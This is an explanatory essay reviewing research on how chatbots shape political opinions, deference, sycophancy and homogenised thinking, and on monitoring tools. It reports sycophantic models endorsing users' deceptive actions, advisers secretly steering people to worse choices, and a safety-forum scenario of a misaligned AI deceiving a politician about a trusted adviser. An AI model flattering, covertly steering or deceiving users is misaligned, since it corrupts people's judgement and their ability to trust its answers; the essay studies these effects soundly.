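John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure how chatbots affect political opinions in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026). He reports that every major chatbot nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

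No real people took part in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the column in UnHerd (2026), describes the method:

1. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and told half of them what to believe, based on survey data.
2. These simulated users discussed political subjects with each chatbot.
3. Burn-Murdoch then averaged the two sides' opinions, giving the user's four times the weight of the chatbot's:

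new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 0 is far left, 100 is far right, and a centre-left chatbot answers at 45 no matter who asks.

| Simulated user | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 5 | 13 |
| Centrist | 50 | 49 |
| Far right | 95 | 85 |

The two hardliners start 90 points apart and finish 72 apart because the formula shrinks the gap by a fifth whenever a chatbot gives both of them the same answer, even if that answer is 0 or 100.

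The gap in the simulation wouldn't have shrunk if the chatbots had told each user what that user already believed. Burn-Murdoch found that the pull towards the centre persisted even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. This is evidence that chatbots write moderate answers even to hardliners, but not that hardliners accept them.

The 20% weight is the weakest part. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but Rosen-Birch points out that the models in those experiments were instructed to persuade, and that the results don't support a one-fifth shift for every user. Even the secretly slanted assistant in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues moved people far less, and ordinary assistants may too.

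Burn-Murdoch also treats moderate opinions and expert opinions as the same, but they often differ. When DiGiuseppe and Robison surveyed 2,414 Americans, 93% held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. On a question like that, an assistant that follows the experts may have to move people away from the middle of public opinion. A model can also look moderate on average while being far to the left on some topics and far to the right on others.

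The comparison with social media needs evidence too. Burn-Murdoch's earlier data showed that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. From Arse to Elbow (2026), a political blog, objects that Burn-Murdoch neither shows that social media is populist nor explains what that would mean. The blog also suggests that journalists have a stake in the matter because they have lost influence to social media.

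### Do people learn more than they would from a search engine?

The best evidence on knowledge comes from Britain. A survey of 2,499 people found that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% did.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in randomised trials with 2,858 people, those who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. The trials varied the issues, the models and the models' instructions. The researchers found little sign of what many had feared, that a single fluent answer, sometimes wrong, would leave people worse informed than a list of varied sources.

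Assistants inform people about as well as search does, which is reassuring about safety but limits how much they can improve public knowledge. Someone who switches from search learns about as much as before, so the public learns more only if assistants attract people who wouldn't otherwise have looked anything up.

Suppose 13% of voters consult an assistant before an election, each gains 10 points on a political quiz, and three-quarters of them would have learned as much from a search engine. Assistants then raise the average score across all voters by 0.13 × 0.25 × 10, or about 0.3 points. If none of them would have searched, the increase is 1.3 points. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* gives a reason to expect the lower figure, since most people will probably keep consuming little political news whatever tools they have.

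The trials also gave people a reason and time to look up political issues, so they show what people can learn from an assistant when they try, but not how many will try. A reader who only glances at one answer may learn less.

### Comparing assistants with Deliberative Polls

Knowing more facts may change someone's opinion, but researchers need a way to tell a good change from a bad one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes that assistants produce with those that happen in Deliberative Polls.

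The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their opinions. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with people who disagree, and question experts from competing sides. Afterwards, they give their opinions again.

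This standard is attractive because people who disagree about road charges only have to accept that the process is fair, not agree on which way opinion should move. Participants hear from opponents, learn new facts and, if they change their minds, do so mostly for reasons they can recognise and accept.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concerned the behaviour of AI chatbots, and the rest covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the control group chatted with it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The discussions lasted ten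 minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their view of at least one proposal.

Opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the Deliberative Polls. The match was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots and for those about ordinary politics, and it held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The control group showed no such match, so discussing the issue seems to have caused it.

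This is encouraging, but an assistant can match the polls and still be slanted. Suppose a poll and two assistants each shifted people's opinions on three transport proposals, measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Deliberative Poll | Balanced assistant | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road charge | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Free buses | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Car-free centre | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

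The balanced assistant moved people half as far as the poll did. The slanted assistant did the same but also raised support for every proposal by 0.5. The opinion changes from both assistants correlate perfectly with those from the poll, because adding the same amount to every change doesn't affect a correlation. Yet the slanted assistant raised support for the car-free centre, which people liked less after deliberating. Researchers would have to look at the proposals one by one to notice this, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences in this way.

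People may also have reached similar opinions in different ways. A café owner who weighs the evidence on takings and one who defers to an assistant's confident answer could both change their opinions by 0.4. Deliberative Polls are an imperfect standard because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. An assistant with access to newer research might be right to move people the other way. Hewitt and colleagues left out issues such as immigration because the facts had changed too much since the polls.

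The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the Deliberative Polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after conversations with an AI. Deliberation also reduced the overall spread of opinion. The spread grew slightly after the AI conversations, though the growth wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that assistants agree with their users more than a room of political opponents would, but they didn't test this.

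This counts against Burn-Murdoch's simulation, in which the gap shrank almost automatically. It counts less against Matthews's prediction that people's sense of reality will converge. Two neighbours could come to agree that the road charge cut traffic by 12% and that takings recovered, and still disagree about whether to have the charge.

The experiment gives Matthews some indirect support, because the researchers found no reliable difference between the six models' effects on opinion, even though Grok was among them. But with twelve topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, which is too few to detect anything but large differences.

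### Asking an assistant how to vote

In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election-related questions to a dozen leading models nearly every day from July until the American presidential election, and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) reports that cues in a question could change the chatbots' answers. Two voters who word the same question differently might therefore get different impressions of a candidate.

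A bigger problem for the idea of convergence is that Grok and GPT made opposite picks when Convovo forced them to choose midterm candidates. The consumer apps would have given few voters such blunt recommendations, but the test shows that models trained on similar text can still recommend different candidates.

An assistant could inform a voter without choosing for her. The café owner could tell it that she cares most about delivery costs and rents, and ask what each council candidate has said about them. She could check the candidates' statements before deciding. This works only if the assistant can find those statements. A candidate for a town council may have put little online beyond a leaflet, and a model might fill the gap with information about the candidate's party.

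Practical mistakes can matter as much as political slant. American voting rules differ from state to state, so the kind of regional mix-up that Full Fact found in the UK could stop someone from voting if it concerned identification or a registration deadline.

### When the experts are wrong

Expert opinion can be mistaken, and convergence can suppress disagreement that would have exposed the mistake. Williams grants both points. Matthews calls the argument "one cheer" for language models and uses network television as a warning. CBS fired a reporter in 1961 for siding with the Freedom Riders. The reporter could have said the same things freely a few years later, because the consensus about segregation had changed even though the facts had not.

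Shared sources also make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose ten newspapers each get one story in ten wrong, and they make their mistakes independently. When one paper gets a story wrong, its readers will often hear the correct version from readers of another. If everyone instead consults assistants that get the same one story in ten wrong, people are misinformed as often as before, but nobody around them can correct the mistake.

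According to Matthews's history of the printing press, printing divided Europe's Christians but also let scholars compare texts side by side and see where they contradicted one another, which medieval monks could seldom do. An assistant that merges its sources into one account makes contradictions between them harder to see, unless the user asks about them.

Experts also don't witness everything. Roper recalls that during the Arab Spring of 2010–2011, people used social media to document abuses as they happened and to coordinate protests. Assistants mostly draw on what others have already published, so they can't replace people who post what they have just seen. Roper also doubts that the companies that control assistants have any interest in challenging the powerful.

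It also matters who decides what the experts think. In their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to defend the consensus among academic economists but left the model to work out what that consensus was. And economics can't settle everything in dispute. One of the six misconceptions was that trade deficits are bad because "factories here shrink and jobs leave". A worker whose factory closed could accept that trade made the country richer on average and still think the result was bad. If an assistant presents a judgement about what matters as an expert finding, it has gone beyond what the experts know.

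These objections are strongest on questions of value and on subjects where experts disagree. They are weak on questions such as whether a vaccine works, where experts are very likely to be right and the main alternative may be a rumour. An assistant could help with both kinds of question if it reported where experts agree, how sure they are, and which parts fall outside their expertise.

### What an accusation of bias does

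Assistants can spread expert opinion only to people who believe them. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions.

To compare three warnings, the researchers randomly assigned the 2,144 participants to four groups before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1. One group read nothing. The second read a general warning that AI can be biased. The third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party. The fourth read the same warning as the third, along with information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

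All the information about Altman was true. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party. So different selections of true facts can make the same company look hostile to either party.

Average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, by 0.93 among those warned about the skewed data, and by 0.86 among those also warned about Altman. This strongest warning made the drop 28% smaller than with no warning. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference, so people seem to react to the idea that an AI is against their side rather than to the idea that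 it is imperfect.

The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation about their misconception, so nobody knows how far agreement would have fallen without one. It would probably have fallen somewhat, because the researchers selected people who had just agreed with a false statement, and some of them would have answered differently if asked again. If 0.20 of the fall had nothing to do with the conversation, the warning reduced the conversation's effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by about a third.

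People who had read the strongest warning kept paying attention and even wrote more. But they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so one such accusation might discourage many later conversations.

Most of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning, which reduced it by similar amounts for Democrats and Republicans. But this was only one message before one conversation. Years of attacks from politicians people trust might weaken the effect more, or people might get used to them.

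An accusation of bias that reaches only one party could widen the gap between the parties, even if the assistant is perfectly accurate. For example, Democrats and Republicans might start out equally mistaken about rent control and all discuss it with ChatGPT, but only the Republicans have heard that it is biased against them. If the experiment's averages applied, agreement with the mistaken view would fall by 1.20 points among Democrats and 0.86 among Republicans. Both groups would be better informed, but 0.34 points apart.

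### Would partisan assistants undo convergence?

People might also leave the mainstream assistants for ones that share their politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes to test five mainstream chatbots and two overtly political ones. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots had not shifted much politically in response to changes in Washington. But new chatbots on conservative social media sites were starting to divide the market. On the left, DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a small "QuitGPT" movement urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

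Even moderately partisan assistants could push people apart. The table uses Burn-Murdoch's formula again, with its doubtful assumption that people move a fifth of the way towards the answer they receive, to compare two cases. In the first, everyone uses an assistant that answers at 50. In the second, people on the left use one that answers at 25 and people on the right use one that answers at 75.

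| Two users' opinions | Gap before | Gap after sharing an assistant | Gap after using partisan assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 95 | 90 | 72 | 82 |
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 16 | 26 |

The partisan assistants still moderate the hardliners, whose views are more extreme than the assistants', but they push the two moderates further apart. Burn-Murdoch's results show a milder version of this pattern, since Grok pushed most people to the right and the other models pushed most people slightly to the left. If Republicans mostly used Grok and Democrats mostly used GPT, people near the centre could drift apart while those at the extremes became more moderate. Burn-Murdoch reports that chatbots still moderate hardliners after accounting for which chatbots each party's supporters use, but that doesn't rule out moderates drifting apart.

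Commercial pressure may slow this sorting. Most people want one assistant for their accounts, their children's homework and their questions about politics, so they would lose a lot by choosing a worse one for its opinions. A social media user loses much less by following a different commentator. But people would lose little by choosing a partisan assistant that was just as good at everything else, and a company could build one by taking a strong model and changing only how it answers political questions. The model would still have to be accurate about tax rules to keep its customers, but few of them would notice if it was wrong about a political issue such as a road charge in another town.

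## Do people who rely on assistants still judge for themselves?

A person can hold an accurate belief without having judged the evidence. Suppose the café owner's assistant correctly tells her that shop takings in the trial town recovered after eighteen months. She might believe it because she opened the trial report and looked for similar towns to compare, or because the assistant is usually right. McKenna imagines someone so deferential to a political commentator that learning the commentator's view of a tax rise is enough to change their own. Such a person could be right about every tax without being able to explain why. Conversely, someone who reasons well from a one-sided summary can reach a false conclusion.

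### When it makes sense to defer

Relying on someone better informed is often the best way to get things right. Suppose the café owner answers 70% of yes-or-no questions about tax correctly, her assistant answers 95% correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the assistant will be right in 89% of those cases. Unless she can tell when the assistant is wrong, she will do worse by trusting herself.

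Patients defer to doctors for the same reason, but they have protections that don't depend on how much the doctor knows. They can ask a second doctor, and they often notice if a treatment fails. A regulator can strike off a doctor who takes bribes from a drug company.

Deferring is riskier without such protections. The café owner will find out if her assistant gets a recipe wrong, but she may never learn whether it was right about the road charge. Asking a second assistant is a weak check if it learned the same mistake from similar text. Her assistant can also change without her trusting it any less, for example if its provider starts selling advertising or gives in to a government.

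### Do people check the answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT on the same screen. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

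| Assistant | Questions people answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Available, and right | 71.0% |
| Available, but wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

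Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator. The 80% figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The researchers also inferred surrender from the answers alone, so they counted a person who studied the explanation and found it convincing the same as one who copied the answer.

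Even though half of the assistant's answers were wrong, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If people kept using it in the same way, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time for them to do as well as people without it. Their mistake was failing to notice which answers were wrong, rather than consulting the assistant in the first place.

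People can check more carefully when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, compared with 20% among other participants. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the money and how much from the feedback. A voter who asks an assistant about a road charge usually gets no payment for being right and no immediate feedback.

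A voter who says "I don't know" has a reason to keep looking, but advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. However, the researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so a usually reliable assistant could have a different effect.

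### Working without the assistant afterwards

If people stop practising a skill, they may be less able to check an assistant later. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give complete answers on request, and others practised without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

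| Task | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone with problems they had to solve alone, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

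People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1% in the control group. In the second fractions experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

How people used the AI may matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the control group. That suggests the groups differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the first problems were similar.

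These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. A longer trial had a similar result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48% higher in practice than those without access, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version designed to tutor students, rather than just give answers, partly reduced the harm.

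None of this research measured political judgement. An adult who forgets how to divide fractions can use a calculator and lose very little. The reading result is more relevant because the café owner would need the same skill to compare her assistant's summary with the trial report.

### Assistants that agree too much

An assistant can also weaken someone's judgement by failing to challenge it. To measure sycophancy, researchers can ask a model a question, then ask it again with "I think the answer is X" added, where X is wrong. If the model was right the first time but switches to X, the user's opinion caused the error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* used this method to test models trained to be friendlier.

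AI models are often sycophantic when people ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to take responsibility.

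Sycophantic chatbots can also harden political views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first rated their support for a policy such as gun control and how certain they were. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made their views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

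Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, while their praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. An assistant could therefore stop complimenting people and still entrench their views. Participants also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they were least suspicious of the chatbots that made their views more extreme.

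Even careful reasoning may not protect people. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot leads a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. An invented example shows one way that agreement can mislead. Suppose the café owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the road charge will ruin her, and that her assistant agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If it agrees with her, she should raise her estimate:

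0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

If she asks again in different words and treats a second agreement as new evidence, she reaches 96%. But if the assistant agrees with whatever she suggests, neither answer is evidence, and she should still be at 60%, even though her arithmetic is correct.

An assistant that argues back can do some good. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% after talking with a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, and changing one's mind isn't proof of better reasoning. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments in which chatbots answered people's own reasons for believing conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which adapted that design, some participants were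 told that a human had written the replies. The chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs even though people knew they were AI, which suggests that people were responding to the counterarguments rather than deferring to a machine.

People consistently preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, so providers that compete for users have a reason to make their assistants agreeable. But ordinary assistants are probably less sycophantic than the ones Rathje and colleagues built for their experiments, since the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested hardly changed the gap between the parties.

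### Do people end up thinking alike?

Sycophancy would push people apart, but assistants could also make people more alike by suggesting the same ideas to everyone. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI essays with 1,039 short essays people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of those from five AI models.

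One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that case. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. Even when the researchers told the models to vary their arguments as much as possible, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments the humans made.

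The human essays may be unusually varied, because the newspaper invited the writers, and editors rarely want five people to say the same thing. The models also wrote their essays without human help, so the comparison can't show that people who use AI come to think alike.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, came closer to testing that. They had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Those who had it write much of their text produced essays that resembled one another. The share of these essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. These participants felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. People who used the AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control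 group.

Participants again chose how much to use the AI, so someone with no strong view about money and happiness might have been more willing to let it write a neutral essay. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study, which used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They had three models revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this claim, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

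A writing tool can also change what its user believes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments in which Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about subjects such as the death penalty. Some received suggestions from an AI the researchers had biased towards one side. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100). Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

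Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a secretly slanted assistant barely changed anyone's views, probably because the task was different. Their participants were mostly doing other things when the assistant mentioned basic income, while Naaman's were trying to work out what to say about the issue itself.

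People can come to agree more while still thinking for themselves. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), people took part in structured discussions where they could hear each other's reasons and object to them. The spread of opinion narrowed on 40 of 44 questions. It narrowed by more than a tenth on 20 questions, compared with 6 in the control group.

The harm is clearer when a group needs its members' different knowledge. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises research which found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Suppose twenty residents each ask an assistant to help them object to the road charge. Each letter might be better written than it would have been without help, but the council might read the same three points twenty times and never learn from one resident that the diversion runs past a school.

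So far there is good evidence that AI makes texts more alike, and that a biased writing tool can shift its users' opinions in one direction. There is little evidence that ordinary assistants make people's opinions more alike, and Hewitt and colleagues found no such effect.

### The trusted adviser

Users come to trust an assistant that is usually right, and that trust could make a rare slanted answer very persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an AI safety forum, makes this argument about AI systems far more capable than today's. "Misaligned" means that the AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

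In the essay's main example, a politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is undermining the politician, and the claim looks just like all the good advice the AI gave before. A think-tank report and many emails seem to confirm it, but AI produced or amplified much of this material too. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies only the weakest counterarguments.

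A politician who checked all of the AI's advice would also work more slowly than rivals who accepted it, and would usually find that it was right. So the argument doesn't depend on people being gullible. Sensible people check a reliable source less often, which makes them more likely to miss an important error.

The café owner might think she is safe because her assistant has a long record of good answers. Suppose she asks it 1,000 questions in a year. She can eventually check 980 of them, such as how to convert a recipe or when a tax form is due. The other 20 are about matters such as whether the road charge would be good for the town. She might have either of two assistants:

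| Type of question | Balanced assistant | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 980 she can check | 97% correct | 97% correct |
| 20 she can't check | All answered fairly | All slanted |

If she begins with a 10% suspicion that her assistant is slanted, the 980 answers shouldn't change it. Let L be the chance of seeing this record, which is the same for both assistants:

chance of a slant, given the record = 0.1 × L ÷ (0.1 × L + 0.9 × L) = 10%

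A good record is evidence against a slant only if the slant would also cause errors on questions she can check. If the slanted assistant got just 90% of those right, fifty correct answers in a row would cut her suspicion from 10% to about 0.3%. So a good record is strong evidence of general competence, but weak evidence against a slant confined to politics. Even an honest assistant may be less reliable on the 20 questions, because its developers also lack a clear way to check the answers.

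A reader's reply to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objects that human technical advisers are already in a similar position. They often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and they have influence without being extremely persuasive. Politicians have learned to discount what they say. This is a good reason to doubt that trust makes an adviser irresistible, but politicians can only discount advice this way if they know which way the adviser leans. Most of the people in Naaman's experiments didn't notice that their writing tool was biased.

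The experiments support parts of the argument. In Shaw and Nave's research, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that an AI that was always wrong stayed persuasive if people never learned the right answers. But neither tested an adviser that was right for months and then wrong about something important. Velez and colleagues came closer. Their participants used an ordinary assistant for four weeks before it became slanted, but the slanted assistant seldom raised the issue. The essay's scenario also requires that no rival AI, colleague or journalist exposes the lie, or that the politician ignores anyone who does.

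### If AI could make any claim convincing

The trusted adviser exploits people's reliance on a source. A philosophical paper, *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could also undermine beliefs people form by weighing arguments for themselves. Its premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may not be reliably truthful. If both are true, finding an argument convincing is no longer a good reason to believe its conclusion.

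Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is information that stops a reason from supporting a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to think it is red. Once you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose that reason, though the wall may still be red.

To apply this to arguments, suppose the café owner thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears a case for it that convinces her. The table shows how confident she should then be in the claim.

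| Persuader | Makes a convincing case if the claim is true | Makes a convincing case if it is false | Chance the claim is true, given a convincing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Super-persuasive | 95% | 90% | 51% |

A convincing argument from a super-persuasive AI is almost worthless as evidence. If such arguments were everywhere and people couldn't tell who had written them, they would have to doubt honest human arguments too. The paper also warns of more motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. An AI that can argue well for anything could always supply that support.

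The claim about truthfulness matters most. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at debunking them. Arguments could therefore keep much of their value as evidence even if an AI is very persuasive, as long as it is much less persuasive when arguing for something false.

McKenna doubts the claim about persuasiveness because people are naturally alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. That may limit how easily anyone can be persuaded. But this alertness only helps when there are signs to detect, and the people who talked with sycophantic chatbots thought the chatbots were unbiased.

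People have always depended on others for most of what they know, which is a good reason to think that relying on an assistant isn't bad in itself. Few people have checked for themselves that smoking causes cancer, and they would know less if they insisted on checking such things. But dependence has worked partly because people rely on many sources, some of which gain by exposing the others' mistakes. If the café owner can't judge the road charge by how convincing the arguments sound, she has to judge who is making them. Her assistant's record with recipes and tax forms won't establish whether she can trust it on the road charge, so she needs other sources that could find its errors and would have a reason to tell her.

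## Which rules and designs would favour people's own judgement?

A café owner who can't tell whether an AI's argument about the road charge is sound could have a second AI check it. Her town could use AI to help residents understand one another's views. Companies and governments could limit what persuasive AI may do, or require its operators to disclose its purpose. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly by measuring whether people are persuaded less. That test is imperfect because rejecting a true and relevant argument shows no better judgement than accepting a false one.

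### A second AI that watches the first

The simplest tool checks factual claims. It would mainly help against targeted persuasion, though people could also use it to check a feed or their own assistant. If a campaign's chatbot cites an invented survey of shopkeepers, a claim-checker could report that no such survey exists. But it would find no error in a text that gives the 5% drop in takings and omits the recovery. The café owner needs a tool that looks for the other side's best case to find that omission.

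Other tools look for manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to steer them to a particular choice, usually a worse one. In half the conditions, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and could send the person private warnings but couldn't block anything.

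The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older, weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for people who can't afford the best AI. The warden helped least with hiring, where the improvement could have been due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When an honest adviser recommended the right choice, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make it. These false alarms matter because most advice is probably honest. Suppose 1,000 people each consult an adviser, and 50 of the advisers are manipulative. At the rates in this experiment, wardens would save about 18 people from a manipulated choice and turn about 82 away from good advice. The two numbers would be equal if about 20% of advisers were manipulative.

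So a warden looks more useful for unsolicited campaign texts, whose senders nearly always want something, than for everyday questions to an assistant. The calculation is a little harsh on wardens, because it counts every departure from honest advice as a loss. In one task, most people who heeded a false alarm found a safer way to give the AI the files it needed.

The timing of a warning matters too. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool in which an animated dog warns people about flattery, brand promotion and other manipulative behaviour. They tested four versions on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a presentation. Only the version that gave warnings at the moment of manipulation, with no reply required, clearly helped. It cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people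 beforehand had no clear effect, and making them write a response to each warning added no clear benefit.

People with the successful version didn't become noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a single manipulative message. Those with the successful version may have weighed the advice more carefully after a warning, or they may just have trusted the dog, in which case the tool moved their dependence from one AI to another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which live fact-checking helped people tell true from false, but led them away from accurate content when the checker was wrong.

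A well-resourced persuader could defeat these tools by testing its messages on popular wardens until none flagged them. A platform could also block the tools from reading its conversations. The feed re-ranking tool on X had a similar weakness, since it could reorder only the posts it could access.

### Whom does the agent work for?

People can trust a screening tool only as far as they trust the company that runs it, and a company that also sells advertising has a reason not to warn them about its advertisers. Salvi and colleagues point out that people can scroll past or block an ordinary online advertisement because it is separate from the content around it. Paid content within an assistant's answer isn't separate, so people can't block it.

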